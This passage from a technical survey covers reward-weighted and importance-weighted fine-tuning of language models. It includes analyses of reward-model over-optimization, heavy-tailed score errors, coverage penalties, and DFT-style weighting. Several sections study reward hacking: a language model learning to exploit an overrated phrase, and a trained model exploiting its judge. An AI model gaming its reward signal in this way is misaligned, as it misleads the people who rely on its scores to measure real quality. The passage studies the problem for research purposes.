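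The best temperature, about 3.3, gives a true quality of only 0.76. As 1/β increases, true quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between reward and true quality under the current target. The covariance starts at 0.33, because the reward model ranks a, b and c correctly, and turns negative once d has gained enough probability.

Capping the weights helps because the cap affects only d, but it would also limit the weight of a response that deserved a 4. The filter does better still, although its target is further from μ than any other in the table. It removes a and b without favoring d over c. A threshold of 4 would keep only d, giving a true quality of zero, so the filter works well here only because c also passes it and is twice as common as d.

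If d is missing from the data, no weighted target can contain it. The target's true quality is then 1.40 at β = 1 and approaches 2 as β falls. This protection is complete, and it comes from the data rather than the weights.

Random noise in the scores isn't enough to cause the fall. If true quality and the error are independent and normally distributed, exponential weights always raise true quality. The share of the reward gain that comes from true quality equals true quality's share of the reward variance, so half of the gain is real if the two variances are equal. Gao and colleagues derive the same share for the expected gold score given the proxy score, and conclude that the decline they observed needs another explanation.

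### How errors spread beyond the data

The exact target describes only the prompts in the dataset. A network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so what it learns from a few overrated responses can affect its responses to other prompts. Suppose a phrase that adds 8 to a response's score appears in one response in 10,000, or about ten in a dataset of 100,000. At β = 1, each of these ten has a weight of exp(8), or 2,981. If the other responses have an average weight of 1, the ten make up 23% of the total weight. If weights were capped at 20, they would make up 0.2%.

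The loss does not confine the phrase to the ten prompts where it appeared. The language model may start using it on prompts whose training responses never contained it, although the exact target rules this out. The language model has learned to exploit the reward model even though no new response has been scored.

Repeated rounds also bring back the search. Four exact rounds at β = 4 reach the same target as one round at β = 1. In the example, true quality after each round is 0.75, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.46. Each round is a mild step, and the mean reward rises every time, so it doesn't reveal that the model got worse after the first round. With real samples, each round can also produce overrated responses that the first dataset lacked. Advantage-weighted regression and DAR were both designed for repeated rounds, so fixed data protects them only when they run on a single dataset.

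### Errors with heavy tails

How well a KL limit prevents exploitation also depends on how often extreme reward errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as x grows, the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if rewards are heavy-tailed under the initial model, some policies have arbitrarily high mean reward at arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. When true quality is light-tailed, these policies may be no better than the initial model.

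Suppose, for example, that the error in the score exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1. The initial model then produces responses with errors above 1,000 about once in a billion samples. A policy that produces them 0.1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the initial model would raise the mean reward by more than 1 at a KL divergence of about 0.013. The divergence is small because these responses are still rare, even though they are a million times as common as before.

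Exponential weights have a more basic problem with heavy-tailed rewards. The average of exp(r/β) is infinite at every temperature, so the normalizer Z and the target don't exist. A finite dataset still gives finite weights, but one response can have most of the total weight. With the same error distribution, the largest error among a million responses is typically about 100. At β = 5, that response has a weight of exp(20), or about 485 million, which is well over 90% of the total. For normally distributed scores, this temperature would give extremely mild weighting, because it is almost six standard deviations of the error.

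Filtering responses by score doesn't avoid the problem. Kwa and colleagues consider a score whose error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true quality of the responses that pass returns to the average of the unfiltered responses, because a very high score is almost always due to a large error. If the error instead has a light enough tail and true quality has no upper limit, raising the threshold increases average true quality without limit.

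Scores from actual reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and the scores were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences that would get undeservedly high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would raise the mean reward by only about 0.02, and the KL divergence would be 13.35 because the chat model was so unlikely to write it. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so more extreme scores may exist.

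Over-optimization should not occur when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, yet Gao and colleagues observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error depends on true quality. In their example, true quality has a standard deviation of 1. Scores for responses within one standard deviation of the mean have errors with a variance of 4, while all other scores are exact. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but almost all the highest scores belong to mediocre responses, so a strict filter selects mostly those. The overrated response d is a simpler case of the same problem.

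A bounded reward, such as Matrenok and colleagues' quantile reward, cannot have heavy tails. In the example, exponential weights on the responses' ranks at β = 0.25 give a true quality of 0.99 at a KL divergence of 0.33, better than any temperature achieves with the raw rewards. But bounding only limits the effect of a reward error and doesn't correct it, so d still has the highest rank and true quality falls to zero as β does. Kwa and colleagues also warn against bounding rewards whose true values are heavy-tailed, such as a stock trader's profits, because training would then not encourage the model to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

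### Coverage and the χ² penalty

Even without heavy tails, KL divergence is a poor measure of how far one can trust a reward model. Suppose training raises a response's probability from one in a million to 1%. This adds only 0.01 × log(10,000), or about 0.09, to the KL divergence, although the reward model's training data probably included few responses like it.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a different measure, the coverage coefficient

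C = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]

where π_ref is the model that produced the data. The response that rose to 1% contributes 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 to C. The coefficient equals 1 plus the χ² divergence, up to the constant factor used in defining the latter. For a weighted target with μ as π_ref, it is also E[w²]/E[w]², the inverse of the effective sample size as a fraction of the data. Weights that leave few effective examples therefore also leave the model relying on scores the data hardly support.

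The coefficient C limits how much the reward model can overestimate a policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap between the mean reward and true quality is at most √(C × the mean squared error of the scores under μ). In the example, the only error is 4 on a response with probability 0.1, so the mean squared error is 1.6. At β = 1, C is 4.69 and the limit is 2.74. The actual gap is almost as large, at 3.14 − 0.46 = 2.68.

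Penalizing the χ² divergence instead of the KL divergence leads to linear weights cut off at zero, the same weights that gave the highest mean reward for a given effective sample size. The table compares them with exponential weights and the filter, this time with d overrated. All three have a coverage coefficient of about 3.3.

| Weight | Mean reward | True quality | KL(π\*‖μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
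| exp(r/1.25) | 2.76 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| r − 0.75, or 0 if that is negative | 2.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 1 if r ≥ 2, else 0 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.20 |

The linear weights give higher reward and higher true quality than the exponential ones, even though their KL divergence is also higher. In this table, true quality rises with KL divergence. But the ranking depends on where the error is, and the filter would come last if the scores were accurate.

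Huang and colleagues combine the χ² and KL penalties in DPO, which changes its loss only by replacing log z with z + log z, where z = π/π_ref. For high rewards, the target ratio z then grows about linearly with the reward instead of exponentially.

Their method, χPO, has a guarantee known as single-policy concentrability: the amount of data needed to compete with any given policy grows with that policy's own coverage coefficient. The trained model therefore competes with the best policy that the data cover well, and is never much worse than π_ref. Without this guarantee, the amount of data needed can depend on the worst-covered policy the network could represent. Huang and colleagues show that KL regularization alone is too weak, and that adding an ordinary SFT term to DPO doesn't fix the problem in general.

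The guarantee assumes that people choose between responses according to a hidden reward, with probabilities given by the logistic function of the difference in reward. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve the guarantee for general preferences. It also covers errors from too few comparisons, but if all the raters prefer confident mistakes to cautious truths, that preference is part of the hidden reward, and more data won't remove it. The guarantee is for χPO, so it doesn't carry over to weighted likelihood, though the argument supports linear or capped weights over exponential ones.

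### Over-optimization in offline preference training

Experiments with preference optimization show that training on fixed data doesn't by itself prevent over-optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tested DPO, which uses a logistic loss, and the related methods IPO (squared error) and SLiC (hinge loss), each with seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

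As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell for all three losses. Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fit the curves well, although these losses used no separate reward model. With weak KL constraints, models often peaked a quarter of the way through one pass over the data and then got worse. The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, showed little or no decline. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but didn't stop the decline.

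Rafailov and colleagues trace part of the problem to the losses. A preference loss depends only on the difference between two responses, so it doesn't fix their total probability. In their example, a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons, one favoring y₁ over y₂ and the other favoring y₂ over y₁. DPO's loss is equally low whether y₁ and y₂ each have probability 0.5 or nearly all the probability goes to y₃, which isn't in the data. In a small artificial task, training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

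Lowering the probability of every response in the data always raises the loss of weighted likelihood with non-negative weights, whereas it can lower DPO's loss. Suppose the data contains only y₁ and y₂, with equal weights. The average weighted-likelihood loss is 0.69 when each has probability 0.5, and 3.0 when each has probability 0.05 and y₃, which isn't in the data, has the remaining 0.9. This is a good reason to expect weighted likelihood to over-optimize less than DPO on the same data. Matrenok and colleagues make a similar argument for squared error on absolute rewards, which also gives each response its own target.

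The experiments show that a network trained on a fixed set of labels can get worse as it fits them more closely. Among models of the same size, the trained policy's accuracy at ranking pairs of responses had no clear relation to its win rate. Models with less capacity or a tighter KL budget also relied more on length, a simple feature that carries over easily to new prompts. If the reward model favors length, a weighted loss can teach the trained model to favor it too.

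### Fresh samples compared with fixed data

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared training on fixed responses with training on fresh ones. A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters labeled the response pairs in four public datasets. Offline training fitted a policy with 770 million parameters to these labels. Online training used them to train a proxy preference model of the same size, which then labeled new responses from the policy. Both used the IPO loss.

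Online and offline training both over-optimized, but online training generally reached a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. This is surprising if the main danger is exploitation of a proxy, because the offline policy was trained directly on gold labels and had no proxy errors to exploit. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing different methods at equal KL divergence, but that warning doesn't apply to the comparison of peaks.

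The proxy became less accurate during online training, as sampling led the policy toward responses unlike the data the proxy had learned from. For much of the run, the policy still gained more from training on its own current responses than it lost from the proxy's errors.

The most relevant test for weighted likelihood used a "best-of-2" loss, a form of filtered imitation that keeps only the winner of each pair. Online training still did better on two of three datasets. On the third, a set of chat comparisons, offline training did about as well overall and slightly better at high KL divergence.

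Tang and colleagues also saved all the responses and proxy labels from an online run, shuffled them, and trained on them as a fixed dataset. With the IPO loss, this barely improved on ordinary offline training. With the best-of-2 loss, it gave about the same trade-off between win rate and KL divergence as online training, so for this loss, which responses the data contained mattered more than whether they came from the current policy. But the saved responses came from policies that were already moving toward high proxy scores, so the search for high-scoring responses had taken place before the data were fixed. A dataset sampled from a heavily optimized model could contain many of that model's exploits.

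Best-of-2 selection is also mild. A model that fits the winners exactly has a KL divergence of only 0.19 from the distribution that produced the pairs. The results are therefore weak evidence about sharp exponential weights, which put far more of the total weight on the highest scores.

### Advantage weights and response length

DAR uses sharp exponential weights on language models, though with fresh samples. He et al. claim that its two KL penalties prevent over-optimization, citing its win over DPO on helpfulness with much shorter responses. The win rates came from a different model than the training rewards, so the gain isn't just a higher score from the same judge.

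However, a reward model can overrate features other than length, and the training judge disagreed with human choices on about a quarter of pairs. The main results use each method's best checkpoint, so they leave out any later decline. In the experiments that varied the temperature and the cap, the same model supplied the rewards and judged the responses, so those results can't show whether the responses improved or the trained model got better at exploiting the judge.

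The difference in feedback between DAR and DPO can also affect response length. Matrenok and colleagues found that QRPO and REBEL, which use the size of the rewards, were less biased toward long responses than DPO and SimPO, which use only their order. SimPO still had this bias, although its responses were shorter overall.

No study in this section plots proxy reward against gold reward for reward-weighted or advantage-weighted regression as β changes. Baheti and colleagues checked A-LoL on fixed data with a second reward model and human raters, which is better than relying on the training score. But they compared finished models, which could miss overoptimization because a model past its peak can still be better than the one it started from.

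## 2021–2026: Importance weights for fixed training data

Weighted training on fixed data can underperform even when every reward is accurate. The responses are drawn from the sampling distribution μ, so how often a response appears depends on what people or an earlier model tend to write. The importance weight π/μ corrects for this, but plain weighted likelihood omits it. Several methods introduced since 2021 include some form of the weight. In most of them, μ is unknown, so they use a substitute computed from the trained model's probabilities.

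### A lower bound on expected reward

In terms of the fixed data, the expected reward is

J(π) = E_μ[(π/μ)·r]

provided that μ can produce every response that π can. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u, and the two sides are equal only at u = 1. If no reward is negative, applying this to u = π/μ gives

J(π) ≥ J(μ) + E_μ[r log(π/μ)]

Only log π changes during training, so raising the right-hand side means raising E_μ[r log π]. This is reward-weighted fine-tuning with w = r. The bound is exact at π = μ and loosens as π moves away from μ, as the running example shows. The expectation-maximization bound has the same optimum but applies to log J.

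| Policy | Probabilities of a, b, c, d | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Optimum of the bound | 0, 0.27, 0.36, 0.36 | 2.45 | 1.83 |
| Almost always d | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.97 | 3.91 | −0.21 |

The last policy is by far the best of the three, but its bound is lower than the bound for μ because the logarithm heavily penalizes moving probability away from b and c, which also have some reward.

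*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) applies the bound to SFT on curated data, which is filtered imitation with a curator as the filter. SFT then maximizes a lower bound on the probability that the curator would accept the model's own responses. According to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), training without negative examples prevents the objective from growing without limit, but it also keeps the model closer to μ, so the model makes less progress before it needs new samples.

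### Putting the weight back

To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg insert another distribution q, which they are free to choose:

J(π) ≥ J(q) + E_μ[(q/μ)·r·log(π/q)]

This bound is exact when π = q. If q is the current model at every step, its gradient is the true policy gradient, estimated from old data. Le Roux tightened the bound in the same way for online advertising. The weights q/μ become very noisy as q moves away from μ, so Qin and Springenberg use a slightly older copy of the model as q and clip or shrink the weights.

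They illustrate the effect with a choice between two levers. The right lever always gives a reward of 1, and the left lever does so half the time. If μ pulls each equally often, the successful attempts contain twice as many right pulls as left ones. SFT on these attempts produces a policy that pulls right two-thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6. Training with importance weights and q = π produces a policy that always pulls right.

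Qin and Springenberg conclude that the weights can recover information from the discarded failures, but this works only because μ is known. Suppose pulling either lever always succeeds, and μ pulls the right one two-thirds of the time. The successful attempts look the same as before, although neither lever is better. With the correct μ, the expected gradient is zero. If μ is wrongly assumed to be even, training again produces a policy that always pulls right, which only exaggerates a habit of whoever produced the data.

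In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions to difficult questions, written by a Gemini model. They could not obtain Gemini's probabilities, so they used the starting model's probabilities as μ. Every solution therefore starts with a ratio of 1, which rises as the model learns to reproduce the solution. The weight measures how far the model has moved toward a solution and gives little information about how often Gemini would have written it.

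The table gives the percentage of correct answers on competition math (AIME and MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| SFT | 56.7 | 94.4 | 60.6 |
| SFT, forced to think longer | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |
| Importance weight per token | 63.3 | 95.2 | 60.6 |
| Importance weight per response | 66.7 | 94.8 | 64.1 |

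The lead over SFT is three of 30 problems on AIME 2024 and seven of 198 questions on GPQA Diamond. Qin and Springenberg took most of the baseline scores from earlier work, so differences in the training or test setup could explain part of these small gaps.

### GOLD and dynamic fine-tuning

Pang and He also did not know μ when they developed GOLD in 2021 for summarization, question generation and translation. They treated all N demonstrations as equally likely, so μ = 1/N and the importance weight is Nπ, where the constant N only rescales the loss. In practice, GOLD gives each token a weight that grows with the model's current probability for it, multiplied by a reward.

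Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), from *On the Generalization of SFT*, leads to nearly the same loss by another route. The derivation rewrites the SFT gradient for a demonstration y\* as an average over the model's own samples:

∇ log π(y\*) = E_{y∼π}[(1[y = y\*]/π(y)) · ∇ log π(y)]

Here 1[y = y\*] is 1 if the sample matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. In this form, SFT is a policy gradient with a reward for exact matches, multiplied by 1/π. The paper blames the factor 1/π for unstable updates and poor generalization, and DFT cancels it by multiplying by π. Applied to single tokens, with p for the current probability of the demonstrated token, the loss is

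L_DFT = −Σ sg(p) log p

where sg means that training treats p as a constant weight. The gradient of each term is −p ∇ log p, which equals −∇p. DFT therefore has the same gradient as the simpler loss −p. It maximizes the average probability of the tokens in the data, whereas SFT maximizes their average log-probability. With a reward of 1 for every demonstration, GOLD's update is almost identical.

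The argument about 1/π is weaker than it looks, because the model would sample an unlikely response rarely enough to cancel its large 1/π factor. SFT also takes y\* from the dataset rather than sampling it from the model. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the gradient with respect to the logits. SFT pushes up the demonstrated token's logit with a strength of 1 − p, which can't exceed 1, and DFT multiplies this strength by p.

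| Current probability p | SFT push, 1 − p | DFT push, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

DFT makes its largest updates on tokens to which the model assigns a probability near 0.5, and very small ones on tokens the model rates very unlikely. Suppose that only the demonstrated token's score changes, in small steps at a fixed learning rate. Raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.5 then takes about four times as many steps with DFT as with SFT, and raising it from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 130 times as many. DFT's weighting is the reverse of focal loss, an older method that gives extra weight to examples the model gets wrong. *On the Generalization of SFT* defends the reversal by arguing that large models are now more prone to memorizing than to underfitting.

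The two losses also have different optima. If the data continue some text with "so" 60% of the time and "thus" 40% of the time, the SFT optimum has the same proportions. DFT maximizes average probability, which is a linear function of the model's distribution, so its optimum is to write "so" every time.

### A large gain that shrank

*On the Generalization of SFT* compares the SFT and DFT losses on five models trained on 100,000 math solutions from the NuminaMath dataset. DFT had the higher average score for all five, with a lead ranging from 1.4 points for LLaMA-3.2-3B to 13.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On some difficult tests, SFT made the models worse.

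In *GFT*, Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the same dataset with both losses. Three tests allow a rough comparison, although the original study used a 500-problem subset of MATH.

| Test | SFT, original | DFT, original | SFT, rerun | DFT, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 43.8 | 64.9 | 60.7 | 64.4 |
| Minerva Math | 13.0 | 20.9 | 24.0 | 23.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 18.8 | 38.1 | 31.3 | 36.4 |

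DFT's scores on MATH are almost the same in both studies, but SFT scores 17 points higher in the rerun. Much of the original gain therefore came from a weak SFT result. The original study's sampling temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, may have contributed. At this temperature, a model that puts a little probability on wrong tokens will occasionally slip in a long solution. DFT concentrates the probabilities, so it could reduce these slips without teaching the model new mathematics.

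DFT did worse on medical questions. In their work on anchored fine-tuning, Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on multiple-choice medical questions and averaged its accuracy over three tests. The model scored 31.4% before this training.

| Training examples | SFT | DFT | Anchored fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.4 | 29.2 | 42.0 |
| 30,000 | 36.0 | 33.1 | 42.0 |
| 100,000 | 35.7 | 38.1 | 40.0 |

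With 10,000 examples, DFT lowered accuracy below that of the untrained model. It passed SFT only with 100,000.

### Weights that move with the model

Zhu and colleagues attribute DFT's instability to a feedback loop. A demonstration with a high probability gets a large weight, so training raises its probability, which increases its weight further. Training concentrates on fewer demonstrations, and the effective sample size falls.

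They also place DFT within the lower-bound framework, by choosing q proportional to each demonstration's frequency times the model's probability for it. They claim that this gives a strictly tighter bound than SFT whenever those probabilities differ, but that can't be true in general. When π = μ, the SFT bound already equals the expected reward, so no lower bound can be tighter, even if the probabilities differ. DFT's success on math therefore needs another explanation.

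In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) measured the feedback loop by dividing tokens into five groups according to their initial probability. Under DFT, probabilities in the groups that started highest rose toward one, while those in the lowest fell toward zero. *PriFT* instead computes the weights once, from the model before fine-tuning. With fixed non-negative weights, the loss again has an ordinary optimum, where the model's probabilities are proportional to the data's frequencies multiplied by the weights.

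On 10,000 medical examples, weighting tokens by the original model's probabilities raised accuracy to 35.8%, compared with 33.4% for SFT. Weights from a copy that had been fine-tuned on 2,000 examples and then frozen gave clearly worse results than weights from the original model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, switching from current to original probabilities raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by 14.8 points. This is consistent with the idea that DFT, which uses current probabilities, makes a model's answers too uniform.

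### Anchors and clips

Anchored fine-tuning keeps DFT's moving weights and adds a KL penalty:

L = L_DFT + λ · E[KL(π_base‖π)]

The model before fine-tuning is π_base, and the experiments use λ = 0.05. With π_base as the first argument, the penalty is an average over the tokens that π_base would have chosen. Its gradient is the same as that of SFT with π_base's predictions as targets, so the loss trains the model on both the new demonstrations and its earlier predictions. The penalty grows large if the probability of a token that π_base favored falls toward zero.

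In the medical experiments, neither the KL penalty nor DFT helped much alone. With 10,000 examples, SFT with a KL penalty scored 31.0% and DFT 29.2%, while anchored fine-tuning, which combines them, scored 42.0%. On math with Qwen2.5-7B and the same amount of data, however, adding the KL penalty to DFT changed the score by about a point at most, and both methods scored far above SFT's 16.7%.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, limit each update instead. They maximize PPO's clipped objective on the demonstrations, with every advantage set to 1:

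min(p/p_old, clip(p/p_old, 1 − ε, 1 + ε))

The probability p_old comes from a recent copy of the model. The gradient is (p/p_old) ∇ log p until a token's probability has risen by a factor of 1 + ε, and zero after that. Just after each refresh of the copy, every ratio is 1 and the gradient equals the SFT gradient. Proximal fine-tuning therefore gives unlikely tokens more weight than DFT does, but raises their probabilities gradually. With ε = 0.28, a token needs roughly 25 refreshes to go from 0.001 to 0.5. Unlike A-LoL, which also clips its ratio, proximal fine-tuning updates its reference model and uses no outside reward.

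Zhu, Xie and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned models on long math solutions and tested them on six math benchmarks and seven others.

| Model and tests | Before | SFT | Proximal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, math | 38.0 | 48.0 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, other | 59.9 | 57.9 | 61.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, math | 20.1 | 36.8 | 35.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, other | 52.7 | 50.5 | 59.3 |

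Proximal fine-tuning raised math scores slightly less than SFT did but preserved much more of the models' performance on other tests. Most of the difference on those tests comes from IFEval, which measures how well a model follows exact instructions. SFT lowered Qwen's IFEval score from 73.9 to 54.4, while proximal fine-tuning kept it at 73.0. Running a short period of SFT before proximal fine-tuning raised math scores slightly above those of SFT alone but lowered Qwen's IFEval score to 55.1, so the clip preserves this ability only if it applies from the beginning. After further reinforcement learning, the models that had started from proximal fine-tuning led by about one point on math and by four to nine points on the other tests.

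### Group fine-tuning and a rerun of its rivals

Gan and colleagues' group fine-tuning combines an outside reward with a partial version of DFT. Each question has eight responses: one demonstration, three from a 72-billion-parameter teacher model and four from the model in training. The method computes each response's advantage relative to the group, as in GRPO, then multiplies each token's gradient by that advantage and by a coefficient. The coefficient is the token's probability p if p is below a threshold τ, and 1 otherwise. If τ were 0.1, the coefficient would be 0.09 at p = 0.09 and 1 at p = 0.11. The coefficient therefore leaves moderately unlikely tokens at the full strength of SFT.

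The next table shows Gan and colleagues' scores averaged over six math tests. They trained the single-response methods on 100,000 examples, and group fine-tuning and GRPO on 10,000 questions with eight responses each.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.5 | 48.3 | 36.6 |
| SFT | 46.8 | 53.6 | 40.0 |
| DFT | 49.7 | 56.8 | 40.8 |
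| Anchored | 43.6 | 58.5 | 36.7 |
| Proximal | 43.9 | 53.7 | 40.4 |
| GRPO | 49.4 | 58.8 | 37.8 |
| Group, without the teacher | 52.5 | 59.3 | 39.1 |
| Group | 54.9 | 61.8 | 41.3 |

DFT beats SFT on all three models, by 0.8 to 3.2 points. Anchored fine-tuning beats SFT on only one of them, and on the smallest Qwen model, it and proximal fine-tuning both score about three points lower than SFT. These failures are not conclusive, because Gan and colleagues had less reason to tune competing methods than their own, but they show that the published gains depend heavily on the model and settings.

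Group fine-tuning has the highest averages, but it samples new responses from the model during training, so its lead is weak evidence of which weights are best for fixed data. Without the teacher, the method falls slightly below SFT on the DeepSeek model.

### Nearly opposite advice

Wen and colleagues' online self-weighted fine-tuning uses a weight of 1 − p̂, where p̂ is an estimated success rate, so it gives less weight to what the model already does well, whereas DFT gives it more. Both papers use the policy gradient to justify their methods.

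The disagreement comes from a factor that each derivation treats differently. With rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate of p, correct answers have an advantage of 1 − p and wrong ones an advantage of −p. Weighting each kind by how often it occurs gives the policy gradient for that problem:

p(1 − p) · (E[∇ log π | correct] − E[∇ log π | wrong])

The policy gradient's weight p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of solving a problem, is small for problems the model nearly always solves. It is also small for problems the model almost never solves, because the model rarely finds a correct answer to learn from. An expert solution supplies that answer, so Wen and colleagues replace the leading p with 1, drop the wrong answers and keep the factor 1 − p. They describe the result as a surrogate for the policy gradient, not an exact form of it.

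DFT keeps the factor p, the model's probability of the demonstrated token, so its gradient on that token's logit is p(1 − p). A policy gradient would have the same expected value if the model were rewarded only when it sampled that token itself. Demonstrations can show the model tokens it would rarely sample, but DFT gives those tokens less weight because they are improbable.

Self-weighting uses the probability that the model solves the problem, while DFT uses the probability the model gives each token of the demonstration. A model can solve a problem nine times in ten and still give the demonstration's first word a probability of 0.01, because it would phrase the solution differently. Both methods give that word little weight. They differ on a problem the model never solves, where the demonstration may consist mostly of routine tokens with one unexpected step that makes the solution work.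 Self-weighting trains on the whole solution at full weight, while DFT trains on the routine tokens and gives the unexpected step almost no weight.

Whether to skip an unlikely token depends on why it is unlikely. Li and colleagues distinguish between tokens that contain something new and useful and tokens for which the model already has a good alternative, where the demonstration may be arbitrary or wrong. SFT updates most strongly on the token in both cases, and DFT gives it little weight in both, because probability alone doesn't distinguish them. This distinction fits the results. A Qwen model specialized in math has probably already learned most of the methods in a NuminaMath solution, so its unlikely tokens may be mostly matters of phrasing. LLaMA-2 is less likely to have learned the medical facts in its training questions. Wang and colleagues trained it on only half of the tokens,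 chosen by their probability under the current model. Accuracy was 33.8% with the less likely half and 27.3% with the more likely half.

Self-weighting has had modest results so far. Wen and colleagues trained small Qwen3 models on 10,000 multiple-choice problems with solutions from a much larger model. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 24.2% on MATH-500 with or without the weights, compared with 36.2% for GRPO. On GPQA Diamond, the weights raised its score from SFT's 15.7% to 20.2%, and that of the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 17.2% to 26.3%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had scored 25.8% before any training, so the weights mostly prevented SFT from lowering its score. GRPO was ahead on both, but it used eight attempts per problem instead of two. Wen and colleagues recommend their method for limited sampling budgets and expect it to help less when the model already solves most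 of the training problems.

### Outside rewards and the model's own confidence

Many of these weights contain no judgment of the response, although their derivations start from expected reward.

| Method | Weight | Outside information in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted fine-tuning | r | Score of the response |
| Importance-weighted fine-tuning | q/μ | None beyond the selection of the data |
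| DFT and anchored fine-tuning | p | None |
| Proximal fine-tuning | p/p_old, up to a limit | None |
| Group fine-tuning | Advantage times p or 1 | Score of the response |
| Online self-weighting | 1 − p̂ | Checker's verdict on the model's own attempts |

If a dataset contains a fluent but wrong solution, DFT will give most of its tokens large weights. Online self-weighting doesn't catch the error either, because the checker grades the model's attempts and not the demonstration, so a wrong solution to a problem the model always fails gets the maximum weight.

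Li and colleagues explain when a model's confidence can replace an outside score. In a simple model with one correct and one incorrect answer, increasing certainty helps if the model already favors the correct answer and hurts if it favors the incorrect one. Their method, SCALE, completes ordinary SFT, freezes the learned change to the network, and then trains small gates that weaken, strengthen or reverse parts of that change to make predictions more certain. On three Qwen models, its average math scores were 1.9 to 6.1 points higher than DFT's, perhaps partly because these models often already prefer the correct step.

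Qin and Springenberg's control experiments come closest to separating the two kinds of information. Each recorded attempt had a score, and they could estimate μ by imitating the complete dataset. On three simulated running tasks with mixed-quality data, SFT on the best tenth of the attempts scored 57.6 on average. Sampling those attempts in proportion to quality raised this to 63.5, and adding importance weights raised it to 67.2, still below the 70.9 of implicit Q-learning. In a simulated kitchen, over three training runs, the corresponding scores were 45.6, 58.2 and 61.8. Sampling by the outside scores helped more than adding importance weights in both cases, and the 3.6-point gain from importance weights in the kitchen is within the spread between runs.

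## 2023–2026: Negative weights and unbounded losses

Most of the weights described so far are zero or positive, so training either ignores failed responses or imitates them weakly. On hard problems, failures make up most of the data. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RIFT*, sampled 32,000 answers to NuminaMath problems from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and only 35% were correct. Negative weights would let training push the model away from the other 65%. But they would also leave the loss with no lower bound, because training can always reduce it further by making failed responses less likely.

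### What failures add

Exponential weights are always positive, so they never directly lower a response's probability. A wrong response loses probability only when better responses to the same prompt gain more. If all eight sampled answers to a problem are wrong and the baseline is the prompt's average reward, each answer has an advantage of 0 and a weight of exp(0) = 1. Advantage-weighted regression then trains the model to imitate all eight wrong answers, whereas filtering skips the problem.

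*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (Hamdan and Yuret, 2025) used a likelihood-ratio model to measure the value of wrong answers on multiple-choice questions. During one critical phase of training, each example improved this model much more than it improved a model trained with SFT on correct answers alone. Plausible wrong answers had the most influence, and SFT on correct answers did little to make them less likely. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) therefore trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. Hamdan and Yuret show that wrong answers are informative, but using a likelihood-ratio model is not the same as putting a negative weight in the loss.

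### A loss with no lower limit

With a weight of −1, the loss for a response is log π(y|x). This is −4.6 at a probability of 0.01 and −13.8 at one in a million, and it has no minimum. For the four responses in the running example, signed advantages give

L = 0.44 log π(a) + 0.03 log π(b) − 0.18 log π(c) − 0.29 log π(d)

At first, lowering π(a) frees probability for better responses. Once π(a) is one in a billion, lowering it further has almost no effect on expected reward, but each tenfold reduction still lowers the loss by about 1.

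Liu and colleagues prove that the loss is unbounded and blame the resulting collapse on exploding gradients. The derivative of −r log π with respect to π is −r/π, which goes to infinity as π goes to zero. But training doesn't adjust probabilities directly. The network produces a logit z for each token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a single token with probability p and r = −1,

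∂L/∂p = 1/p, but ∂L/∂z = (1/p) · p(1 − p) = 1 − p

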